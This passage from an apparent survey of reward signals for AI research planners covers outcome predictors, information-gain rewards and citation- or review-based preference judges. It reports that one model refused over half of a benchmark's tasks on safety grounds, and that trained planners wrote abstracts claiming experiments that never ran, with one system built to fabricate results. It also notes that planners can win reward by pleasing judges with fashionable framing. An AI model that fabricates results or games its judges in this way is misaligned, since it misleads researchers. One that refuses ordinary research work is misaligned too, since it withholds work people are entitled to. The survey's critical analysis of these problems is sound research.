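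Physical experiments are harder to predict. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to eight hours, web access and a graphics processor to rank laboratory experiments by their measured outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average rank correlation, 0.478, but refused more than half of the 100 public tasks on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.431 across all 100. In a typical run, the agent put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order. These scores may understate the models' general ability, because the organizers left out comparisons that follow a simple trend and chose most of the tasks partly for their difficulty.

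A figure of 64% is close to the accuracy of LM2LM's calibrated predictor, so a laboratory predictor might be good enough to begin training a planner. Keeping it accurate would be harder, because each correction would need a physical experiment.

Averaging the scores of several predictors would not necessarily help either, because any mistake they all make would remain in the reward. The agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another and only 0.33 with the measurements. Tu and colleagues attribute this to shared rules of thumb, such as assuming that a result always rises or falls with one property.

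Accuracy also depended heavily on what the laboratory measured. In one of 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, models ranked battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, and every model scored at least 0.89. In another, the models ranked the same electrolytes by how wide a range of voltages each could withstand, and scored between −0.55 and 0.07. A planner rewarded with those voltage predictions could have learned to prefer the worse electrolytes.

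A trainer who can pay for only a few real experiments would want to know which predictions are most likely to be wrong. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that models' reported confidence was a poor guide to this. On 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they reported. These models are now about a year old, and newer ones may be better at judging their own predictions.

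Training a model specifically to predict can produce a more useful measure of confidence. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 497,000 machine-learning programs and their printed outputs. On new programs for the same 17 competitions, its predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best prompted model. It also predicted the program's score to within 5% in 78.1% of cases, but copying a common score from past programs for the same competition was already that accurate in 55.2% of cases.

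The model first predicts whether the program will crash and with what kind of error. The probability it gives to that answer serves as its confidence, and all its predictions were more accurate when this probability was high. Ko and colleagues used the model to guide a search, not to train a planner. Their agent actually ran a program if the confidence was low or the predicted score was a new best. The second rule resembles LM2LM's calibration, since both check the predictions that would cause the most harm if they were too high.

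A wrong prediction does less harm in a search than in training. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) used predictions only to choose which of an agent's candidate solutions to run. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could run small pilot experiments first. If the predictor picks a bad candidate, the agent wastes one run but still gets the real result, whereas in training the same mistake makes the planner more likely to propose similar plans.

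### Mixing predicted and measured rewards

LM2LM uses real results to improve the predictor, but every reward the planner receives is still a prediction. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) mixes predicted and measured rewards. Its agents write programs for data-science competitions. A frozen copy of the starting model predicts how well each program will do, and the software also runs the programs in about one group in ten.

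The WMRL method has a correction for each of two kinds of prediction error: random errors and consistent bias. Random errors partly cancel over many updates, but the paper's analysis shows that a consistent bias can keep the result below the best possible one, however long training continues.

To correct the bias, the software fits a curve that converts predicted scores into measured ones. The spacing between scores matters because training compares each program with its group's average. Suppose three programs have predicted scores of 0, 0.8 and 1. The average is 0.6, so the middle program becomes more probable. If programs with a predicted score of 0.8 usually score 0.2 when measured, the corrected scores are 0, 0.2 and 1. Their average is 0.4, so the middle program becomes less probable. To limit the effect of the noise, the software gives measured groups more weight than predicted ones,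 and raises that weight when the corrected predictions become less accurate.

The table shows the average percentile that the agents reached among human competitors on competitions outside the training set.

| Source of rewards | 4-billion-parameter agent | 9-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| Mixture without corrections | 13.5 | 16.8 |
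| Real runs only | 15.2 | 18.8 |
| Mixture with both corrections | 16.4 | 21.6 |

Adding some real results to the predictions helped little without the corrections. With the corrections, training the larger agent took 349 processor-hours, compared with 1,174 for real runs only. Surprisingly, the corrected mixture also outperformed real runs, but only by one to three points. The scores are averages over several attempts by the same trained agent, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

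WMRL's curve never reverses the order of two predictions, so if the predictor ranks a bad program above a good one, the bad program's corrected prediction will still be at least as high as the good one's. LM2LM's growing list of records does not have this limit.

*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied when to use real feedback and which predictions to check. The task was not scientific: agents shopped in a simulated online store, where software can check every purchase. Training on real feedback alone gave a success rate of 63.5%, and training in a language model's imitation of the store gave 56.5%. Three schedules that began with 30 updates on real feedback and then mixed the two sources gave 64.5% to 68.5%, with 40% fewer real groups. Mixing the sources at random from the start gave 61.0%. With 200 test tasks, each figure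 has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the order of the better schedules is uncertain.

The predictor's errors were mostly failures counted as successes, as LM2LM's optimizer case would suggest. Between updates 30 and 75 of training in the imitation store, purchases that it wrongly counted as successes rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 attempts, while those it wrongly counted as failures stayed between 8 and 12.

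Some wrong predictions don't affect the agent. If the predictor calls all eight attempts in a group successes and all eight failed, the rewards are still equal and the group has no effect on training. But a single mistake in a group of mixed results changes the advantage of every attempt. Mao and colleagues therefore used a small classifier to estimate how much a check would change each group's advantages, and checked the quarter of groups with the largest expected change. Starting from an agent already trained in the imitation store, this gave a success rate of 61.0%, compared with 53.5% for checking groups at random. Checking the groups whose predicted rewards varied most needed no classifier and gave 56.5%.

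## Rewards for testing hypotheses and gaining information

A chemist who wants a high yield can use the measured or predicted yield as the reward. That reward is much less useful to a chemist who wants to know why a catalyst stops working, because an experiment can give a high yield and leave every explanation as plausible as before.

### What a hypothesis reward can measure

One option is to reward agreement with data the model has not seen. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained a language model to judge biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain kind of cancer cell. The model read up to 16 results from related experiments and stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The software then compared this probability with the result of the experiment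 that had tested the hypothesis directly, and gave a reward of:

1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the held-out result supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. The formula gives the highest average reward when the predicted probability matches how often such hypotheses hold. For example, if hypotheses of some kind hold 70% of the time, a model that predicts 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79, while one that predicts 1 gets 0.70. The trained models, called Ibis0, gave more accurate probabilities than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which did significantly better than predicting 50% every time.

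Ibis0 evaluates hypotheses that someone else has chosen. If a planner writes its own hypotheses and is rewarded whenever the data agree with them, it can earn high rewards by proposing only obvious ones.

A second option is to reward the planner when a hypothesis survives an attempt to refute it. This works only if a false hypothesis would probably fail the test, so the planner must not be free to choose easy tests. In *Openhagen Worlds*, the verifier checks the agent's final decision about a claim, so a correct refutation can also earn a reward.

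The third option is to reward an experiment for how much it changes what the agent believes. This reward doesn't depend on which hypothesis is right, and software can estimate it before anyone runs the experiment.

### Expected information gain

Statisticians measure uncertainty about a set of hypotheses by its entropy, in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits when one of them has a probability of 90%, and to zero when one is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment is the expected fall in entropy:

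expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the experiment

The average covers every possible result, weighted by how probable the current beliefs make it.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and a planner can choose between two experiments:

| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if hypothesis 1 is true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of success if hypothesis 2 is true | 0.9 | 0.1 |
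| Overall chance of success | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of hypothesis 1 after a success | 50% | 90% |
| Probability of hypothesis 1 after a failure | 50% | 10% |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

A planner rewarded for successful experiments will choose A, which cannot distinguish the hypotheses, while one rewarded for information will choose B, even though B fails half the time. Running B a second time has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits, because the first result has already removed much of the uncertainty. Rewarding information therefore discourages repetition even without a separate bonus for novelty.

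### Planning a series of experiments

In sequential Bayesian experimental design, the software usually computes the expected information gain of each possible experiment, runs the one with the highest, updates the probabilities and repeats. The computation can be slow, and choosing one step at a time ignores what later experiments could add. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the second problem with the example of cutting a line into three pieces as evenly as possible. The best single cut is in the middle, but the best pair of cuts is at one third and two thirds.

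Deep adaptive design trains a neural network that reads the earlier experiments and their results and outputs the next experiment. The training takes place in simulation:

1. The software draws a "true" hypothesis at random from the initial beliefs.
2. The network chooses an experiment, a simulator draws a result, and they repeat this for the whole series.
3. The software compares the probability of all these results under the true hypothesis with their average probability over all the hypotheses. It adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of this ratio.

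The logarithm, averaged over many simulated series, equals the total information gained over a series. The network can therefore learn to begin with a less informative experiment that makes a later one more useful.

The average over all the hypotheses is usually impossible to compute exactly, for instance when the unknown could be any point in a plane. Foster and colleagues replace it with an average over the true hypothesis and *L* others drawn at random. On average, the resulting score is a lower bound on the real information gain. If the simulator is right, the network therefore gains at least as much information as its average score, a guarantee that LM2LM's predictor did not give.

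The bound also cannot exceed log(*L* + 1), which limits how much information the score can measure. With *L* = 1,023 alternatives, the highest possible score is 10 bits, however informative the experiments are. More alternatives raise the limit but require more computation during training.

Foster and colleagues train the network by working out how a small change in each experiment would change the score. That requires experiments that can vary continuously, such as where or when to take a measurement. Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed this restriction by giving the planner a reward after each experiment:

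reward = log(probability of the true hypothesis after the result / its probability before)

These probabilities are relative to the sampled alternatives. In the two-hypothesis example, a result of B that points to the true hypothesis raises its probability from 50% to 90%, for a reward of 0.85 bits. A misleading result lowers it to 10%, for a reward of −2.32 bits. Misleading results occur 10% of the time, so the average reward is again 0.53 bits. The rewards add up to the score for the whole series, but giving them step by step makes learning easier. On one task, the planner's information gain was 11.7 with step-by-step rewards and 9.8 with a single reward at the end.

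### How much looking ahead helps

The table compares trained policies with methods that choose one step at a time. The figures are in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits, and all except those for the infection task are lower bounds.

| Task | Number of experiments | One step at a time | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding two hidden signal sources (Foster and colleagues) | 30 | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| Finding two hidden signal sources (Blau and colleagues) | 30 | 7.8 | 11.7 |
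| Measuring how people value delayed payments (Foster and colleagues) | 20 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Estimating the rate of an infection (Foster and colleagues) | 4 | 2.08 | 2.11 |
| Estimating how predators consume prey (Blau and colleagues) | 10 | 4.52 | 4.46 |

The advantage is large for the hidden sources, modest for delayed payments, and within the margin of error for infection and prey. In another task, from economics, the trained policy gained at least 14.0 nats of information. The bounds on the one-step method's gain were 9.5 and 24.4 nats, so it is unclear which was better.

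Looking ahead explains only part of even the large differences. In the first row, choosing positions at random gained 8.3 nats, almost as much as the one-step method. Foster and colleagues suggest that one-step methods can do poorly because they only approximate the updated probabilities after each result.

A smaller test, with one source on a line and two measurements, removed that problem because Foster and colleagues could compute the exact best choice for each step. The one-step method measured at the centre and then picked a side at random. The trained policy measured slightly to the left of the centre and then searched to the right, which gave more information in total.

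Trained policies also choose experiments much faster. On the hidden-source task, deep adaptive design made all 30 choices in 0.05 seconds, while the one-step method took about two and a half hours. Speed matters in a survey, where a participant is waiting for the next question, but it matters little in the prey task, where each experiment runs for 24 hours and the slowest method takes 81 seconds to choose one.

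### Training a language model to ask informative questions

These policies are small networks, each trained for a single well-defined problem. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a language model that plays Twenty Questions. The hypotheses were 200 animals, an experiment was any yes-or-no question, and the result was "yes", "no" or "maybe". GPT-5 estimated the probability of each answer for each animal. The question's expected information gain, computed from these estimates, was the reward for GRPO. The planner was a small version of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, and it reasoned in text before asking each question.

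With so few hypotheses and answers, the software could average over all of them. The planner received a reward of 0.53 bits every time it asked a question like experiment B, whereas a reward based on one actual answer would be 0.85 or −2.32 bits. Training on the expected gain worked better for animals, plants and countries, but not for celebrities.

The trained planner solved more games than the original model in all four categories, although it had trained only on animals. It also did better than most of the alternatives that estimated information gain from the language model's own beliefs. One of these calculated information gain during play and took about 40 minutes per game, compared with 39 seconds for the trained planner.

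Kriz and colleagues then trained another copy on Twenty Questions about diseases and tested it on simulated medical interviews. GPT-5 played the patient, and a separate copy of GPT-5 made the diagnosis from the answers. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 skin cases whose diagnoses were not in the training set, and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other specialties. These gains are uncertain because they amount to four and five extra correct diagnoses, but the probability given to the right diagnosis also rose in both groups.

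Kriz and colleagues found that looking ahead helped most in a task they designed to require it. Some questions in this task revealed nothing by themselves but made later answers useful. A planner rewarded over two steps identified the disease much more often than one rewarded over a single step. The benefit was small in ordinary Twenty Questions.

A language model can also help choose experiments without being trained to choose them. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), the model proposes a short list of experiments, and software selects the one with the highest expected information gain.

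Igoe and colleagues used Ibis0 in a similar way to pick from 16 biological experiments. Their software used Ibis0 for the probabilities and a second trained model to simulate the results. The first experiment it chose gave 0.155 bits of information on average, compared with at most 0.062 for any model asked to pick an experiment directly and 0.023 for a random choice.

The advantage over prompted models may be smaller than in those figures, because Igoe and colleagues measured the information with a version of Ibis0, and the method they were testing also relied on Ibis0's beliefs. When they instead measured the probability the beliefs gave to the correct answer, their method was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. When simply asked to pick an experiment, Ibis0 chose no better than the other models. Training it to judge evidence had not taught it to look for informative evidence, so it still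 needed the explicit calculation.

### Rewards for surprise

Expected information gain requires a set of hypotheses from the start, but in open-ended discovery the agent also has to decide what to ask. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) used surprise as the reward for such an agent.

The agent receives a dataset without a research question. GPT-4o proposes a hypothesis, and the agent writes code to test it on the data. The software asks GPT-4o several times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result. The software then turns the answers into two belief distributions and measures how far apart they are, a quantity called Bayesian surprise. A finding counts as surprising only if the average belief also crosses 50%. For an agent with accurate probabilities, the average Bayesian surprise over all possible results equals the expected information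 gain.

AutoDiscovery arranges hypotheses in a tree and develops branches that have produced many surprises or that it has rarely explored. It uses surprise only to guide this search, so it doesn't show that a reward for surprise can train a better planner.

Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, the search produced 5–29% more findings that counted as surprising than other search methods did, by the same measure it was trying to maximize. People with graduate degrees in science and engineering were surprised by 67% of its findings. When the search instead used GPT-4o's own ratings of how surprising, interesting or useful a hypothesis was, people were surprised by 11%, 15% and 21% of the findings, respectively. But people rated the findings about equally interesting and useful whichever reward had guided the search.

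A reward for surprise can also reward noise. Suppose hypothesis 1 is true and one run of experiment B has already raised its probability to 90%. A second success, the expected result, produces a surprise of only 0.10 bits. A chance failure returns the probability to 50% and produces 0.74 bits, even though it moves the agent away from the truth. Blau and colleagues' reward would be −0.85 bits for the same failure, but computing it requires knowing which hypothesis is true, which is possible only in a simulation.

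One remedy is to reward the expected information gain rather than the surprise after a single result. If the probabilities are right, pure noise has an expected gain of zero. A coin flip, for example, is hard to predict, but its chance of landing heads is the same under every hypothesis. Repeating surprising experiments would also expose many flukes, but would take more laboratory time.

But language models' probabilities are often wrong. Igoe and colleagues found that every model they tested overreacted to evidence. The untrained version of Qwen3 that answered without reasoning changed its probabilities about eight times as much as the results justified. An agent like this, if rewarded for surprise, would earn reward for results that mean very little. Training with the squared-error reward nearly removed the problem in one version of Ibis0. But the version with the most accurate probabilities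 overall still changed them more than twice as much as it should have, so accurate predictions do not guarantee a good measure of surprise.

An agent rewarded for surprise can also receive that reward repeatedly for what is essentially one discovery. AutoDiscovery prompts GPT-4o for its initial belief without mentioning the agent's earlier findings, so a close variant of a known result can count as surprising again. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) gave the belief model the 25 most similar earlier findings before prompting it, which reduced the number of surprises by about 37% overall. The extra information removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, perhaps because some earlier findings were misleading.

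Correcting the reward in this way barely changed the number of findings that remained surprising in light of earlier ones. Changing how the search chose hypotheses increased that number by 30.6%. The new search skipped a hypothesis if earlier findings had already substantially changed the model's belief in it, and it preferred hypotheses unlike those already tested.

### When the right hypothesis is missing

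Computing expected information gain requires the probability of each result under each hypothesis. A physical formula can supply these probabilities for a signal that fades with distance, but few biological hypotheses are that precise. The method of Blau and colleagues can handle a formula that has no usable derivatives, but it still has to compute the probability of each result. Implicit deep adaptive design, a follow-up to deep adaptive design, learns from simulated results and does not need explicit probabilities. Kriz and colleagues used GPT-5's estimates, and Igoe and colleagues trained their own simulator. A learned simulator can be wrong in the same ways as an outcome predictor.

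A missing hypothesis is harder to detect. Suppose that neither hypothesis in the example is true, and that under the real explanation experiment B also succeeds 90% of the time. After three successes, the software will give hypothesis 1, which is false, a probability of 99.9% and credit the planner with almost the full bit of information. Checking whether the results fit hypothesis 1 would not reveal the mistake, because they do fit it. Only an experiment for which hypothesis 1 and the real explanation predict different results could reveal it, and the reward gives the planner no reason to look for one.

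Kriz and colleagues tested a milder case by training a planner on 100 mammals and then asking it to identify animals of any kind. During training, "Is it a mammal?" had an expected gain of nearly zero because the answer was always yes. This planner did much worse than the untrained model on animals that were not mammals. It also did worse on mammals than a planner trained on a mixed set of 100 animals, perhaps because that planner had learned a wider range of useful questions.

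Widening the set of hypotheses in advance helps. Planners trained with 200 animals transferred to other categories better than those trained with 100. But a scientist working on an open question cannot list every explanation beforehand, so other researchers let the set grow as results come in. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes new families of mathematical models, and separate software fits each family to the data and weighs it by how well the evidence supports it. On four benchmarks, the method predicted results more accurately and recovered the exact formula more often than agents that relied on a language model alone.

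*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes an agent that uses a language model to propose a main hypothesis and alternatives. While confidence in the main hypothesis is low, the agent chooses experiments on which the candidates disagree. Once confidence passes a threshold, it switches to experiments that refine the main hypothesis. This saves experiments if that hypothesis is right, but if the correct one is not yet among the candidates, the agent may stop looking for it too early.

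## Rewards from expert and community preferences

Expected information gain measures how much an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about a question, but not whether the question is worth answering. A planner can gain a full bit of information by testing whether a trivial variant of a known method works. Scientists judge which questions are worth answering when they choose projects or review grant applications, and several groups have tried to turn those judgements into a reward.

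Preferences also let a trainer rank plans that have no common unit of measurement. For example, a chemist can say whether a new synthesis is more interesting than a new way of measuring reaction rates, even though the two can't be compared by yield. Nobody has to run either plan first, which makes the reward easy to obtain but also often misleading.

### Why trainers ask for comparisons

Experts' scores are noisy. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers rate papers from 1 to 10. On average, a reviewer's score differed by 1.16 points from the mean score of the paper's other reviewers. That is larger than the difference between the average scores of submitted papers (5.5) and accepted ones (6.4).

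Some of this disagreement comes from reviewers using the scale differently. Suppose a strict reviewer gives two papers 3 and 5, and a lenient one gives them 6 and 8. Their scores are three points apart, yet they agree about which paper is better. Asking reviewers to compare the papers removes this noise, but not any real disagreement about what matters. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Jingqi Tong and colleagues add that there is no agreed standard for scoring a single idea, but they assume, without testing it, that comparisons are more reliable.

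### A judge trained on citations

Asking experts for comparisons is expensive, so Tong and colleagues took theirs from citations. Their method, reinforcement learning from community feedback, first trains a judge and then uses it to train a planner.

They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, drawing on 2.1 million papers posted to arXiv by the end of 2024. Without this matching, the judge could do well just by picking older papers or papers from fields where papers get more citations. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

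The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in text, and predicts which has more citations. Tong and colleagues trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In testing, they presented every pair in both orders and counted the answer as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score zero. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.3% before training, so it must have chosen mostly by position.

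The 30-billion-parameter judge rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. It also improved on papers and measures that were not in its training data:

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same fields and period as in training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
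| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, as scored by the company Altmetric | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

A separate judge trained only on computer science also improved in other fields, from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics and from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics.

These tests are easier than choosing between two good plans. In the main test, the paired papers' citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count. The ICLR pairs came from the highest- and lowest-rated tenths of each year's papers, with a median rating difference of 6.1 points. A planner's ideas for the same task are likely to be much closer in quality.

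### A tournament among the planner's own ideas

The planner reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes eight ideas for follow-up projects, each consisting of a title and abstract. The judge compares every pair of ideas, making 28 comparisons, and an idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages as usual. Tong and colleagues used the smaller, 4-billion-parameter judge, which had scored 77.3% on the main test.

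A tournament handles cyclic preferences, which Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent, by giving the ideas in a cycle equal credit for their matches against each other. It also almost always provides a training signal for the planner, because eight ideas rarely all win the same number of matches.

However, the reward only measures ideas against others in the same group. Every match has one winner, so the group's average reward is always 0.5 regardless of the ideas' quality, and the training curve cannot show whether the planner is improving. The reward also does not reflect how much better the winner is. If the judge ranks eight ideas consistently, the top one gets an advantage of +1.53 and the bottom one −1.53, even when the eight are nearly identical.

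The KL penalty does little to restrain the planner either, because Tong and colleagues set β to only 0.001. In the optimal planner under this penalty, an idea that starts out a thousand times less probable than another becomes equally probable if its win rate is just 0.7 percentage points higher. Training can therefore, in principle, move the planner far from the kind of text that the judge assesses accurately.

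The trained planner and its original version each proposed an idea starting from each of 200 papers, and three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which idea was better. The trained 30-billion-parameter planner won 81.5% of these comparisons, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from after the training period. Training also raised the planner's average win rate against ideas written by the three voting models from 30.3% to 54.2%.

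No person judged the planner's ideas, and nobody tested them. The three models were asked which paper would get more citations, the same question the judge received during training. Their majority vote was right 84.4% of the time on real papers, but it may be less accurate on the planner's ideas, which have no results to judge.

Another comparison suggests that much of the improvement came from learning to write what an ordinary language model already preferred, rather than from the citation data. When Tong and colleagues trained the planner using the 4-billion-parameter judge before its citation training, the planner still beat the original in 73.0% of contests. Training the judge on citations raised this by only 8.5 percentage points.

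### Value or fashion

A paper can be cited because it was useful, but also because it had a famous author, a crowded topic or a convenient name. Tong and colleagues controlled for author and topic by building 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer-science professor and came from the same subfield and quarter, and 245 pairs whose texts were closely similar in topic. Training still improved the judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these pairs, so they had learned more than which professors and topics attract citations.

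The judge's transfer to ICLR scores is further evidence that it learned something about quality, because ICLR reviewers read the whole paper, usually before it has collected many citations. But the judge also improved on Altmetric scores, which measure attention in news and social media. A judge that had learned what is fashionable would probably do well on both.

The judge's written reasoning often relies on what is fashionable. In one pair, it chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a framework for extracting structured information from documents, partly because of the brand and the media attention such reports get. The choice was correct, but learning that Google's reports get cited does not help a planner make its ideas more valuable.

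The three voting models gave similar reasons for preferring the trained planner's ideas. In one contest, both ideas were meant to stop reinforcement learning from narrowing the range of a model's answers. The original planner proposed changing the model before training, and the trained planner proposed a bonus for exploring uncertain answers. Gemini called the second idea "better-branded", and GLM-5 favoured it because researchers adopt and cite changes to a reward function more readily than changes to pre-training. In another contest, GLM-5 mentioned "alignment with current research trends". Ease of adoption is a merit, but a careful replication that leads researchers to abandon a popular line of work may be very valuable and still lose on these grounds.

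Citations also take time to accumulate. The counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, when the oldest were about a year and a half old. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers are ignored at first, and that their controls cannot remove every bias. The controls, such as matching authors and topics, also address only how the judge predicts citations. They do not test whether highly cited papers are better.

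A more basic problem is that the judge's training does not match its use. The judge learned from abstracts of finished work, in which a claimed improvement usually refers to an experiment that someone ran. The planner writes abstracts in the same style about work that nobody has done. Its abstract for the exploration bonus claims that "empirical validation" across three kinds of task revealed a wider range of correct solutions, though no validation took place. The original planner's abstract also contained made-up results, so training did not introduce the problem, but the reward did not discourage it.

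### Simulated peer review

CycleResearcher, the planner built by Weng and colleagues, writes whole machine-learning papers, and their method explicitly includes inventing the results. They first trained it to imitate 12,696 published papers. Its reward comes from a second model, CycleReviewer, which they trained on ICLR reviews. CycleReviewer writes several reviews of each paper, from the most critical to the most favourable, and averages their scores.

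CycleResearcher received only the reference lists of 4,152 recent papers and wrote three new papers from each list. CycleReviewer scored the three, and the highest-scoring paper was paired as the winner against the lowest-scoring one. Weng and colleagues trained the planner on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of direct preference optimization that needs no copy of the starting model, and then repeated the process with new papers. To save time, they ran no experiments and had the planner fabricate the results sections.

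No experiment validated any hypothesis during CycleResearcher's training. The feedback was a simulated reviewer's opinion of a paper with made-up data, and SimPO raises the probability of the winning text relative to the losing one without estimating a policy gradient from rewards. Ren and colleagues nevertheless write in their survey that the system uses "hypothesis validation feedback" and policy gradients to learn better experimental design. CycleResearcher therefore provides no evidence for the survey's claim that feedback from experiments can lead planners to new strategies.

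The simulated reviewer's scores differed by 0.92 points on average from the mean score of a paper's human reviewers, leaving one out, compared with 1.16 for an individual human. But a model can achieve a low error partly by avoiding extreme scores. The simulated reviewer made the right accept-or-reject decision 74.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for individual human reviewers.

Training on the pairs raised the average simulated score of the 12-billion-parameter planner from 5.12 to 5.36. Preprints by human researchers scored 5.24 and accepted papers 5.69. When Weng and colleagues had the planner write 100 papers and kept the one that CycleReviewer rated highest, the average rose to 7.02.

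Three experienced reviewers then each read ten papers selected in this way, without knowing who had written them, and gave them an average score of 4.8. This is below the average for ICLR submissions and more than two points below the simulated score for papers chosen by the same procedure. The procedure had mostly selected papers that CycleReviewer overrated. The experts still preferred these papers to those of an earlier system, AI Scientist, which averaged 3.6.

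Language models may also weight criteria differently from the experts they replace. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) cites research in which reviews written by language models concentrated on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than experts' reviews did. This bias is a drawback when the planner being trained is supposed to find new strategies.

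### One researcher's taste

Citations and peer review average over many people, but an individual scientist may want ideas that suit their own interests. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate planner for each of five "researchers" (two PhD researchers and three language models). Each researcher rated the same 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 real requests. The humans used a scale from −2 to 2.

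For each researcher, Gu and colleagues trained a reward model on that researcher's ratings and then used it to train a planner with GRPO. They tested the reward models on requests not used to train them. On the first PhD researcher's pairs, the model trained on that person's ratings ordered 76.6% correctly, and the model trained on the second's ratings ordered 74.7% correctly. On the second researcher's pairs, the second's model ordered 80.0% correctly and the first's ordered 74.6%. Most of what a reward model learned from one PhD researcher therefore also applied to the other.

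Reward models trained on the language models' ratings were much worse at predicting human judgments, with 45.8% to 67.1% accuracy. These models also received a literature review that the human-trained models did not, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about the 81.5% win rate in the tournament experiment, where every judge was a language model.

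The PhD researchers then compared ideas from their own planners with ideas from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, without knowing which was which. One chose their own planner's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17. Random choices would give 19 or more about 10% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the training worked. The three language models chose their own planners' ideas in 57% to 68% of 76 pairs. They also chose these ideas more often than those of a planner trained for another language model, but the researchers did not make that comparison, so it is unclear whether a planner can learn what distinguishes one person's taste from another's.

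Taste alone made a poor reward. Gu and colleagues subtracted penalties for ideas that were unoriginal, impractical, unimportant or incoherent, or that presented hoped-for results as established facts. A planner trained without these penalties lost 69 of 76 comparisons against the full version, while one trained without the taste score lost 51. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language-model researchers, judged these comparisons, so even by its own preferences the penalties mattered more than the model of its taste.

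Rating 2,000 ideas takes a lot of a scientist's time. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only 15 comparisons from each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms to learn their preferences. A language model assesses every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. The software starts with weights for these criteria that fit the wider community, then adjusts them to the individual's choices. It can also add conditional rules for preferences that no fixed set of weights would capture.

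The researchers sometimes made opposite choices between the same two proposals, particularly when one was stronger on some criteria and weaker on others. A reward averaged over researchers who disagree would reflect a compromise that none of them prefers. Fan and colleagues used their method to rank proposals, not to train a planner, though its output could serve as a reward.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

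All of these rewards rest on the assumption that ideas people prefer on paper tend to be better. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* by having ideas from their earlier study carried out. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, and came from human experts and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the earlier study, expert reviewers had scored the agent's ideas higher than the human ones.

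In the new study, 43 researchers each received a randomly assigned idea without being told whether it came from a human (19 ideas) or an AI (24 ideas). They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after the researchers carried them out.

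| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

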